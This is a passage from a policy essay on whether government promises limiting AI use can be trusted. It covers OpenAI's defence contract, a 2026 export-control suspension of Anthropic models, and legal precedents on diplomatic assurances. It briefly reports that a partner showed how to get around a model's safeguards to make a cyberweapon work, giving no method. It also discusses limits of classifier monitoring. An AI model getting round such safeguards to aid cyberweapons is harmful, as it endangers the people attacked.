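OpenAI has already responded to the worry that the government will change the law. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the department must keep to today's standards even if the laws change. But in the published clauses, only the department's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, 25 January 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the names and don't appear to specify which version applies. Unpublished clauses may specify the versions. Even so, freezing the law wouldn't help the protesters, because the government already held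 the view that it can buy location data without a warrant before the contract existed.

OpenAI also runs the models in the cloud, where it controls the safety systems. This prevents the department from loading a model onto a drone that has no connection to OpenAI. It protects less against the courthouse query, which an analyst would run in the cloud anyway. OpenAI says it can check use with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. But a classifier would receive a table of coordinates and a question about them, and might not be able to determine whether the phones belonged to Americans or why the analyst was asking.

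It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a request that the department considers lawful. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in Transformer, said that the answer depends on how the contract ranks the permission for all lawful uses against OpenAI's control of its safety systems, and neither side has published that language.

OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to work alongside the department. If they can see individual queries, they could notice things that a classifier misses, which would make this the most useful of the four replies. But the government decides who holds a clearance, so it could remove an engineer who objected. An engineer who stayed could complain to OpenAI but couldn't lawfully tell the protesters or a newspaper anything classified.

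Finally, OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But Tillipman has pointed out that a government contractor generally can't terminate because the government is in breach, although some types of agreement allow the parties to negotiate broader rights. If OpenAI has such a right, it would still have to discover the violation and then risk a large contract on its reading of "deliberate", in a dispute with a customer that blacklisted an OpenAI competitor on the day the deal was struck. Even after termination, the Army would still have the list of addresses.

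Outsiders cannot settle most of these points without the full contract. In March, The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language, and neither OpenAI nor the department provided it. In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the department released a document that contained a clause on "minimal refusal rates". If the clause is in force and means what it appears to mean, OpenAI has promised that its models will seldom refuse the military's requests, which would be hard to reconcile with full control over its own safety systems.

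The department's lawyers had confirmed that the document was accurate, but a department representative later told The Intercept (2026) that it may have been a draft and that he was unsure exactly what it was. The episode therefore doesn't prove that the clause binds OpenAI, but it shows that readers can conclude little from selected paragraphs of a contract, since a single sentence elsewhere can override them.

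### A secret meaning for "relevant"

The loose readings of OpenAI's contract are so far only possibilities. But government lawyers did adopt a loose reading of Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, a court accepted it, and the public didn't find out for seven years.

Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a court to order companies to hand over business records and other "tangible things" for investigations into terrorism and foreign intelligence. Congress renewed the section in March 2006 and required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most people would take that as a safeguard that lets the FBI get a suspect's hotel bills but not everybody else's.

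In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret, ordered telephone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on the president's authority alone, so the order gave an existing programme a basis in statute.

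The government's argument went roughly like this:

- terrorists' contacts appear somewhere in the country's call records;
- analysts cannot know in advance which records those are;
- they can find them only by searching across all the records;
- all the records are therefore relevant, because the few that matter are among them.

Each step has some merit. Courts do let grand juries and parties to lawsuits demand large sets of documents in which only a few turn out to matter. But under the conclusion, "relevant" would exclude almost nothing, because the same four steps would justify collecting records of every bank transfer or travel booking in the country.

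Defenders of the programme pointed to its internal rules. An analyst could search only from a telephone number that the NSA reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and in 2012 fewer than 300 numbers met that test. These limits were serious, but they came from the secret court's orders rather than from the word Congress had chosen as the limit, which no longer restricted the programme. The government could ask the same court to loosen them without the public knowing.

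Secrecy made this reading hard to challenge. Only the government's lawyers argued before the court. The telephone companies had to keep the orders secret, and none contested one before the programme leaked. The court did not issue a full opinion defending its interpretation until August 2013. Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned in 2011 that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way that would shock Americans, but classification rules stopped them from explaining further.

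This became public because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the orders, and the Guardian published it in June 2013. Until then the government could have said that it collected only relevant records, which was true under its own interpretation. Reinterpretation can therefore be harder to catch than a concealed breach. An official who hides a breach knows that she is breaking the rule and may worry that a colleague will find out, whereas NSA officials had a court order as assurance that they were obeying it.

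Once judges could discuss the reading openly, they disagreed about it. A federal judge in New York upheld the programme in December 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court overruled him and called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later with the USA Freedom Act, which made the government narrow each request with a "specific selection term", such as a person, account or address. The programme's supporters noted that Congress had renewed Section 215 twice while classified explanations were available to its members. The appeals court was not persuaded that Congress had knowingly approved a reading that the public, and many members, had never seen.

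OpenAI is in much the same position as those members. It has agreed on the word "tracking" with a department whose lawyers may already have a classified opinion defining it. Laperruque asks how the company will deal with legal reasoning that neither the public nor a court has reviewed. He recalls the Justice Department's 2001 memos defending dragnet surveillance and torture, which later officials withdrew as unsound. A shutdown law would raise the same problem. If a Secretary of Homeland Security could decide in a classified memo that organising protests "poses a risk", an advocacy group could read the published statute without knowing that its account was in danger.

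### No licensing in June, and a licence ten days later

Substitution doesn't require anyone to stretch the meaning of a word. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and the order included a sentence to calm the fears this raised.

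That sentence, section 3(c), begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and goes on to name "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order "explicitly prohibits" such a requirement, and Tech Policy Press wrote that the text "explicitly forbids" the FDA approach.

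Both descriptions overstate the text. An order that does not authorise licensing leaves any existing authority for it unchanged. The sentence also applies only to "this section", which covers the voluntary scheme. Section 5(a) preserves every power the law already gives a department or its head, and section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. A cautious lawyer for an AI company would have concluded that the voluntary scheme could not by itself become a licensing system, but that the president had promised nothing about any other power.

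The Washington Times reported that companies worried about the length of the review period, which an earlier draft had set at more than 30 days. They were bargaining over a voluntary review, and seem to have focused on that rather than on a power they could not refuse, which the text did not cover.

The Commerce Department used it on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement would last "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it switched both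 models off for everybody that evening, three days after Fable 5's public release.

Lutnick relied on export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. These rules allow the Commerce Department to "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence, without public notice or consultation. Just Security describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling exports of semiconductors to China. The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

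It is doubtful that export controls cover access to a chatbot. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch, since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet he restricted foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access,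 which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. So the Fable 5 order may also stretch the meaning of a word, in this case "export".

The two sides gave very different accounts of why it happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make a cyberweapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. In Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. One official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another official who blamed the company's "recklessness". iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic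 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter itself warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models.

Anthropic denied that there was an emergency. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor software flaws already known to specialists. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity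 executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, the Atlantic Council reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private. In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

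The government did not violate the wording of the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and Lutnick used a power that section 5(a) expressly left unaffected. If Harvard Law Review's analysis is right, he may have exceeded what export law allows, as a lawsuit filed on 23 June claims, but that would not be a breach of the order.

The government's actions fit the spirit of the order less well than its wording. Trump had written in its opening lines that his government would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the press and industry understood that nobody would need a licence to release a model. Ten days later Anthropic needed one in practice, and its product returned to the market when a cabinet secretary announced that he had approved it. The administration's best defence is that it acted against two models over a specific reported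 weakness and did not make every developer apply for permission. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but a weaker defence of how the administration treated Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot tell from the available evidence whether the restriction was a security measure or the result of a grudge. The warning came from outside the government, and Lutnick lifted the restriction within three weeks, which someone trying to ruin Anthropic would have had little reason to do. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. The June order did not require officials to provide more evidence.

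### Drafting rules

Better wording could have closed most of these gaps. For the courthouse query, a stronger clause might read:

*The Department will not use the system to produce a list of people who attended a political event in the United States, or to find where they live, unless a judge has issued a warrant for each person or device. This applies to data that the Department has bought or already holds, and whether or not other law would permit the use. If this clause conflicts with another, this clause prevails.*

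The most important change is that the clause describes an output. OpenAI would no longer have to prove what the analyst intended, only that the model produced a list of protesters. The vaguer request to rank the whole city would fall under the clause as soon as somebody used the ranking to pick out the protesters. A classifier or an engineer also has some chance of recognising an output.

Each of the other changes addresses one loose reading. "Whether or not other law would permit the use" replaces "consistent with applicable laws", and "will not" replaces "the Department understands". The reference to data that the department already holds prevents it from arguing that searching that data isn't surveillance. The last sentence settles which clause takes precedence if OpenAI's safety systems block a lawful request. If a contract must refer to other laws, the drafters can attach dated copies.

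A ban on outputs will sometimes stop a legitimate search, such as one for somebody who planted a bomb at the protest. The warrant exception exists for such cases, and it lets a judge decide instead of the department's lawyers.

Section 215 shows why a statute needs a rule about how officials interpret it. Even if Congress defines "relevant" carefully, officials can reinterpret the definition in secret. A statute can bar officials from relying on a legal interpretation until the government has published it with only the operational facts removed. The USA Freedom Act partly did this by requiring the government to review the secret court's significant opinions for release. It also set a clearer test than relevance. People who disagree about whether a million records are relevant will usually agree on whether a request names a person.

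A promise prevents substitution only if it covers the result and every power that could produce it. The June order could have said that no federal official would use any authority, including export controls and government purchasing, to require permission for the release of an AI model, except through a stated emergency procedure. A president can limit how his own officials use their discretion, so he could have signed such a sentence, though he could have revoked it ten days later. The exception is necessary because some models may need to be taken offline quickly. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government first to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Under that rule, Anthropic's critics and defenders would have had a written finding to debate.

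These rules conflict to some extent, because a specific clause is harder to reinterpret than a broad ban but easier to get around. Drafters usually deal with this by writing a general ban, adding specific examples, and stating that the examples do not limit the ban. For a shutdown power, the general part might forbid any federal action that cuts off a political party's access to AI without a judge's prior approval. The examples would name the shutdown order, the export licence, the supply-chain designation and the informal telephone call.

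## How courts decide whether a government's assurance can be relied on

Better drafting leaves a government fewer excuses for breaking a promise, but it doesn't show whether the government will keep it. Judges have had to predict this for decades in deportation and extradition cases. A country that wants to send someone to a state that may mistreat them often asks that state for a written promise, called a diplomatic assurance. A court must then decide whether the promise reduces the risk enough for the person to be sent.

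### Sweden's deal with Egypt

Ahmed Agiza, an Egyptian, claimed asylum in Stockholm in September 2000. An Egyptian military court had convicted him in his absence of belonging to a terrorist group and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Sweden's security police considered him a leading member of a terrorist organisation, which he denied. The UN Committee Against Torture's *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005) describes how a senior Swedish official went to Cairo in December 2001 to ask for guarantees. Egypt promised that Agiza would have a fair trial and that nobody would torture or execute him. The head of the Egyptian security service made the promise, and Sweden later argued that no one in Egypt was better placed to keep it.

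The Swedish government rejected Agiza's claim and deported him on 18 December, on an aircraft offered by the CIA. He had no chance to appeal. The Swedish ambassador first visited him in prison five weeks later. Agiza told him that guards had hit him, that he had spent the interrogation period blindfolded, and that an interrogator had threatened his family. He did not allege systematic torture, but his mother, who saw him that day, said he had told her about electric shocks.

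Swedish diplomats made almost thirty visits in just over three years, usually meeting Agiza in the prison superintendent's office, where the staff served soft drinks. In March 2003 he told them directly that Egyptian officers had tortured him with electricity. When they asked why he hadn't mentioned it before, he replied that it no longer mattered what he said. Egypt denied the allegation and would not agree to an independent inquiry.

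Egypt broke at least one of its promises. Human Rights Watch (2006), which monitored Agiza's new trial in April 2004, called it flagrantly unfair, and the UN committee agreed that Egypt had breached the guarantee of a fair trial. The committee only had to decide whether Sweden should have foreseen the risk of torture, so it did not rule on whether Egyptian officers had tortured him. It decided that Sweden should have foreseen the risk, because Egypt's widespread torture of security prisoners was well known. The assurances, which included no means of enforcement, were not enough to protect him.

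One member, Alexander Yakovlev, dissented, saying that Sweden had acted in good faith on what it knew in December 2001 and that most of the evidence against it came from later events. That is a reasonable objection to the use of Agiza's later complaints, but anyone who read the guarantees at the time could have seen that they contained no means of enforcement.

A government that has relied on a promise has its own reasons for not wanting to find it broken. After deporting Agiza, Sweden left his first complaints out of its submissions to the UN Committee Against Torture. In 2003 the committee, unaware of them, found the same guarantees good enough for Agiza's wife, partly because Swedish officials were monitoring compliance. Sweden explained that publicity could have led to reprisals against Agiza or, if his complaints were false, damaged relations with Egypt. His lawyer thought Sweden wanted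 to avoid embarrassment.

The UN Human Rights Committee examined the case of Mohammed Alzery, whom Sweden had deported on the same flight, and criticised the diplomats' visits to him. The visits began after the most dangerous weeks had passed, and the diplomats did not insist on seeing him alone or bring a doctor. An overseer of AI shutdown orders could also arrive too late. If officials suspended a political party's account in early October and the overseer arrived five weeks later, the November election would be over.

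### The eleven factors in Othman

Britain tried to do better with Omar Othman, a preacher known as Abu Qatada, whom it considered a threat to national security. Jordan had convicted him in his absence and would retry him if he returned. In 2005 the two governments signed a memorandum on how Jordan would treat people Britain deported there. In *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. The United Kingdom*, decided in January 2012, the European Court of Human Rights listed eleven factors for judging such a promise. The table phrases each as a question.

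| What the judges ask | Jordan's case |
|---|---|
| Have we seen the terms? | Yes |
| Are they specific? | Yes, more so than in any earlier case before the court |
| Can the person who gave the promise bind the state? | Yes, the king himself supported it |
| Will officials lower down obey it? | Probably, because senior officers of the intelligence service that would hold Othman had approved it |
| Does the promise concern something already illegal there? | Yes, which made the judges more sceptical |
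| Does the European Convention on Human Rights bind the state? | No |
| Are relations between the two states strong, and has the state kept similar promises? | Relations were long-standing and very strong |
| Can anybody check? | A small Jordanian organisation, the Adaleh Centre, would visit him |
| Does the country investigate and punish torture? | Hardly ever |
| Has it mistreated this person before? | He said that it had |
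| Have courts in the sending country tested the promise? | Yes, a British tribunal had cross-examined expert witnesses about it |

The fifth question matters because a promise to obey existing law can be hard to trust. A government that already ignores its law against torture may also ignore a promise not to torture. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in 2002, in a case that the European Court of Human Rights quoted, that a promise not to execute someone is easier to monitor than a promise not to torture him, because a state carries out the death penalty openly through its courts. Similarly, outsiders could check a promise not to issue formal shutdown orders against political parties more easily than a promise not to threaten their AI supplier by telephone.

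Othman's lawyers argued that a state which broke its binding treaty against torture would not keep a non-binding memorandum. The judges agreed that torture in Jordan was "widespread and routine", but they thought the memorandum would protect him anyway, because Jordan valued its relationship with Britain and his fame meant that people around the world would be watching how he was treated. In terms of the commitment condition, his fame raised both the chance that a breach would be detected and the harm to Jordan if it was, so the same text would have protected an unknown prisoner less.

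Human rights groups that intervened in the case doubted that anyone would report a breach, because Jordan would not want to admit one and Britain would not want to endanger future deportations. The judges answered that Britain had a broader interest in seeing Jordan comply. That looks optimistic given Sweden's conduct in Agiza's case. The Adaleh Centre had no direct experience of monitoring prisoners. It received generous funding from the British government, which made it more independent of Jordan but not of Britain.

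The court still stopped the deportation. Jordan had promised not to torture Othman but had not promised to exclude evidence obtained by torturing other people, and there was a real risk that prosecutors would use such evidence at his retrial, according to a press release from the European Court of Human Rights (2012). Britain and Jordan then negotiated a treaty that dealt with this evidence. Othman returned in July 2013, and Jordanian judges acquitted him in two trials the following year. This is a single, unusually public case, but it shows that a court can get a better promise by refusing an incomplete one.

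British courts rejected the assurances that the UK government had obtained from Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, according to a review the UK government published. The tribunal thought Gaddafi would probably keep his word, but it could not rule out that a ruler whom nobody could restrain would suddenly change his mind.

### Rwanda: sincerity was not enough

In April 2022 Britain and Rwanda signed a memorandum under which Britain would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda and Rwandan officials would decide their claims. Rwanda promised not to return refugees to countries where they would be in danger. The promise did well on several of the Othman questions. It was public and detailed, a committee would monitor it, and Britain paid £140 million that month and made further payments conditional on compliance. But by its own terms the memorandum was not binding in international law, and nobody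 could enforce it in court.

A lower court accepted an arrangement that relied on a friendly state's promises. It deferred to the government's experience in judging such promises and said it would overrule the government only on compelling evidence. The UK Supreme Court rejected this approach in *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023). It held that judges must give weight to the government's opinion but must assess the risk themselves, especially when they have evidence of what the other state has already done.

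That evidence was damaging:

- Between 2020 and 2022 Rwanda's asylum committee rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis that the UN refugee agency knew of. Over the same period Britain accepted 98 per cent of Syrian claims.
- Rwanda's law allowed rejected applicants to appeal to its High Court, but nobody had ever done so, and British officials had doubts about the judges' independence in political cases.
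- Rwanda sent two Afghans back towards Afghanistan while it was negotiating with Britain, and expelled a Syrian six days after signing the memorandum.
- Under an earlier agreement with Israel, Rwanda had promised not to send refugees on to danger. In a passage quoted in The New Arab's *Refugees, Rwanda, and the rule of law*, the judges found that it had "routinely clandestinely moved" them to Uganda.

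British officials had not investigated how the Israeli agreement worked, but the UK Supreme Court held that it should still be considered, because a government that breaks a promise to one state may break the same promise to another. By the same reasoning, an AI company weighing a promise from the Commerce Department should look at how the department has treated the company's competitors.

The five judges unanimously ruled against the British government. They accepted that Rwanda had made its promises in good faith, but its officials had little experience of deciding individual claims and did not seem to understand what the promise required. This kind of failure is unintentional, so it fits none of the four ways a holder of power escapes an assurance. A Secretary of Homeland Security might likewise sincerely promise to spare political critics and then rely on analysts who can't tell a protest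 group's account from a hostile foreign one.

### The American promises about Julian Assange

The United States has a far better record than Rwanda of keeping promises to British courts, so the dispute over Julian Assange was mostly about the wording of its promises. American prosecutors wanted the Australian founder of WikiLeaks for 18 offences of obtaining and publishing secret material, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2024). In January 2021 a British judge refused to extradite him because he might kill himself in a very restrictive American prison.

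The United States then promised not to hold Julian Assange under "special administrative measures", a regime of severe isolation, or in its highest-security prison in Colorado. But it reserved the right to do either if he later did something that met the test for it. Amnesty International argued that a promise with such an exception was no guarantee. In December 2021 the High Court accepted the promise. The judges thought it reasonable for the United States to keep a power that depended on Assange's future conduct, and they pointed to the long history of extradition between the two countries.

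The judges were right that few governments would give up a prison power regardless of what the prisoner did. An exception based on his future conduct is also narrower than one that lets the government do whatever it thinks necessary. But American officials would have decided whether his conduct met the test, and British judges could not have reviewed their decision once he was in the United States. If a promise about AI shutdowns needs an exception for users who turn dangerous, an independent judge should decide whether a user has become dangerous.

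By March 2024 the argument had moved to free speech and the death penalty. PBS's *Assange can't be extradited until U.S. rules out death penalty* reports that two High Court judges gave the United States three weeks to guarantee that Assange would not face execution and would have the same First Amendment protection as an American citizen. A prosecutor had suggested that foreigners might not have it.

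The United States ruled out the death penalty, and Assange's lawyers accepted this as binding and unambiguous, according to The Conversation's *Julian Assange's appeal to avoid extradition will go ahead*. But the United States promised only that he could raise the First Amendment's free speech protections and try to rely on them, and added that American courts alone would decide whether they applied. In May the judges allowed him to appeal on that point. They never decided the appeal, because he pleaded guilty to one charge in June and went home to Australia.

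American prosecutors can promise not to seek the death penalty because that decision is theirs, but they can't promise how a judge will rule on the First Amendment. They could still have promised not to argue that Assange's nationality deprived him of its protection, and The Conversation notes his lawyer's complaint that the assurance did not commit the prosecution to support him. When a promise looks weak because other people make some of the decisions, it helps to check whether whoever made the promise has committed to anything on the decisions they do control.

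### Three American promises about European data

European Union law generally allows companies to send personal data to another country only if the data will have protection there essentially equivalent to the EU's. The United States has offered safeguards against its own surveillance three times. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the first set, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

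In the 2020 case, *Schrems II*, the judges found that American law let intelligence agencies collect more data than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights against those agencies that they could enforce in American courts. Privacy Shield offered them an ombudsperson at the State Department instead. But the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection from dismissal, and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. This safeguard fails the survival test because the government that might break the promise could disable or ignore it.

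President Joe Biden replaced it with an executive order in October 2022. American agencies may now collect data only as far as is necessary and proportionate to listed objectives. Europeans can complain to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can issue binding orders to the agencies. The European Commission found these protections adequate on 10 July 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Latombe Case*.

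The new review court corrects much of what was wrong with the ombudsperson, but the promise still depends on whoever is president. The president can revoke the order or add to the list of objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. People who complain to the court get the same reply whether or not it finds a violation, so they never learn whether anyone spied on them.

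Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court refused on 3 September 2025, partly because the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's judges only for cause. It assessed the facts as of July 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's removal of members of the US privacy oversight board in January 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), but the appeal did not suspend the framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

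A court that reviews a promise only once judges it by the conditions at the time, which can change. If judges approve an assurance because independent officials monitor it, and the president removes those officials two years later, the approval rests on a safeguard that no longer exists. The Commission must keep checking the safeguards and can suspend the framework, but suspending it would disrupt a great deal of European business.

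### A checklist, applied to OpenAI's military contract

Most of what the judges looked for comes down to five questions:

- Specific wording: could two people who dislike each other agree on what would break the promise?
- Authority to bind: does the person who gave it control everyone who could do the forbidden thing?
- Past record: has this government kept similar promises, including promises to others?
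- Independent monitoring: can somebody with no stake in the answer check soon enough, and in private?
- Remedy: can the person harmed get an order that the government must obey?

The survival test is a way to judge whether a safeguard works after a breach. The checklist helps people decide beforehand how far to rely on the promise. The table applies the checklist to the ban on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, using the terms OpenAI has published.

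| Question | What outsiders can see | Assessment | What they cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | The ban names purchased data but covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance | Partly met | Whether an unpublished clause overrides the ban |
| Authority to bind | The department can commit its own staff, and its intelligence agencies need a new agreement to use the service | Met for this department, but no other department has promised anything | Who signed the final text |
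| Past record | The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data in bulk without warrants | Poor on this subject | Whether the department has kept this promise so far |
| Independent monitoring | OpenAI runs classifiers and has engineers with security clearances | Not met, because OpenAI is a party to the contract and the government controls the clearances | Whether the engineers can see individual queries |
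| Remedy | OpenAI says that it could end the contract | Not met for the people under surveillance | Whether OpenAI has that right against the government |

OpenAI is in a similar position to Sweden. It persuaded its staff and customers that the promise was good enough, so it would be embarrassed to discover a breach, and it could lose a large customer by announcing one. Its engineers may be honest, as the Swedish ambassador may have been, but outsiders cannot check what the engineers report or whether OpenAI passes it on.

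Withholding part of a written promise should count against it. In the deportation cases, a government that wanted to rely on an assurance had to show that it was good enough. Azerbaijan lost a case before the UN Committee Against Torture in 2007 partly because it had not given the committee the assurances it had received from Turkey, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in Othman's case. By that standard, a company that publishes only selected paragraphs of a promise has not yet shown that anyone should rely on them.

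Outside review of a classified contract is possible even if the department has good reasons for keeping parts of it secret. In Othman's case, the British tribunal also heard secret evidence, and security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued for him in the closed sessions. He complained that this was unfair because he could not answer evidence he had never seen, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted the arrangement. A cleared lawyer with no ties to OpenAI or the department could read the whole contract and say publicly whether any clause overrides the ban.

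### Where the comparison breaks down

Jordan, Rwanda and the United States each made promises to a party that could withhold something they wanted. Britain could keep Othman in London and stop paying Rwanda, its judges could refuse to hand over Assange, and the EU can cut off the flow of data. The judges could also act before any harm occurred, while the person was still outside the control of the government making the promise. An American opposition party has no such leverage over its own government's shutdown orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security already has power over the party's AI supplier, and no foreign court will enforce her promise.

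The comparison works better for a rival state. If the United States promised China to use its powers over AI only against dangerous systems, China could threaten to retaliate for a breach. But China could not take the dispute to a court that both governments obey unless they agreed to create one.

Domestic judges can partly take the place of the foreign court, but a legislature can limit what they may consider. Goodwin-Gill's *Introductory Note to R (AAA (Syria) and Others)* describes how the British government responded to the Rwanda ruling by turning its memorandum into a binding treaty and passing the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024*. The treaty addressed one objection to the original promise. The Act required judges to treat Rwanda as safe regardless of the evidence. A new government abandoned the plan in July 2024, before any forced removal had tested the treaty.

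Misuse of emergency powers over AI is harder to judge than torture because it depends on the official's motive. No reason justifies torture, so a doctor who finds burns on a prisoner doesn't need to know why the interrogator inflicted them. But suspending an account could be an abuse or a sensible response to a cyberattack. To tell which, an overseer needs to see the order, the official's reasons for it, and the messages that led to it.

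In torture cases, courts also block a deportation whenever there is a real risk of torture, however dangerous the person being deported may be. If legislators applied that standard to emergency powers over AI, they could never grant one, because every such power carries a real risk of misuse. They have to weigh that risk against the danger of being unable to stop an out-of-control system. Even when that danger justifies the power, a weak score on the checklist is a reason to narrow it or add safeguards.

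## How governments have kept such promises

Governments have used emergency powers over AI only a few times, as in the Fable 5 order of June 2026, so there is less evidence about whether they keep promises to limit these powers than there is for older emergency powers. Governments in Germany, India and Singapore each promised to limit an unusual power and then went past the limit. Australia made nearly the same promise as Singapore and largely kept it. It is doubtful that France's government promised anything, although France often appears on lists of broken promises.

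### Germany's Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933 Adolf Hitler, chancellor for less than two months, asked the Reichstag, the lower house of the German parliament, to let his cabinet make laws without its approval, including laws that departed from the constitution. He needed a two-thirds majority. *The Enabling Act*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that he was 31 votes short even after removing the Communist deputies, so he courted the Centre Party, which represented Catholics.

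Hitler told the deputies that his cabinet would use the Enabling Act's powers only for vital measures and in a limited number of cases. He said the powers threatened neither the Reichstag nor the Reichsrat (the upper house, which represented the states), and that the president, the states and the churches would keep their rights. The Act put some of this into law by barring the cabinet from making laws that affected the two houses as institutions and by leaving the president's rights untouched. It would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the one then in office (clause quoted in History on the Net's *Hitler Consolidates Power With the Enabling Act*).

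According to German History in Documents and Images, the Centre Party also received a promise that the government would respect the integrity of the Catholic Church. Centre politicians later said that their leader, Ludwig Kaas, had been waiting for a letter from Hitler confirming his concessions, and that it never came. These politicians had reason to justify their vote, so their recollections are weaker evidence than the speech.

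Hitler broke his word after eight days, when the cabinet used the Act on 31 March to dissolve most of the state parliaments and redistribute their seats. A week later it gave itself the power to dismiss Jews and political opponents from the civil service. The Centre Party dissolved itself on 5 July, and on 14 July the cabinet made the Nazi Party the only legal party in Germany.

The limits in the text of the Act lasted longer, and they failed in different ways. The limit protecting the Reichstag failed through crude reinterpretation, since the institution survived but only Nazis and their guests sat in it. In January 1934 this Reichstag authorised the cabinet to write new constitutional law, and two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat, whose protection was thus removed by amendment. On 1 August 1934, the day before President Paul von Hindenburg died, the cabinet merged his office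 with Hitler's, although the Act protected the president's rights. The Reichstag extended the Act in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 Hitler decreed it permanent, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House*.

The government printed its laws in the official gazette, so the breach was public. But the people who could see it either had no way to stop it or chose not to try. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* notes that German judges did not challenge the Act. They had at least one chance to do so in June 1933, when Hitler's main coalition partner, Alfred Hugenberg, left the cabinet and a judge could have asked whether the "present government" named in the expiry clause still existed.

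The Allied powers repealed the Enabling Act of 1933 in September 1945, after defeating Germany. The West German constitution of 1949 tried to prevent another such act by requiring any statute that lets the government issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that authority.

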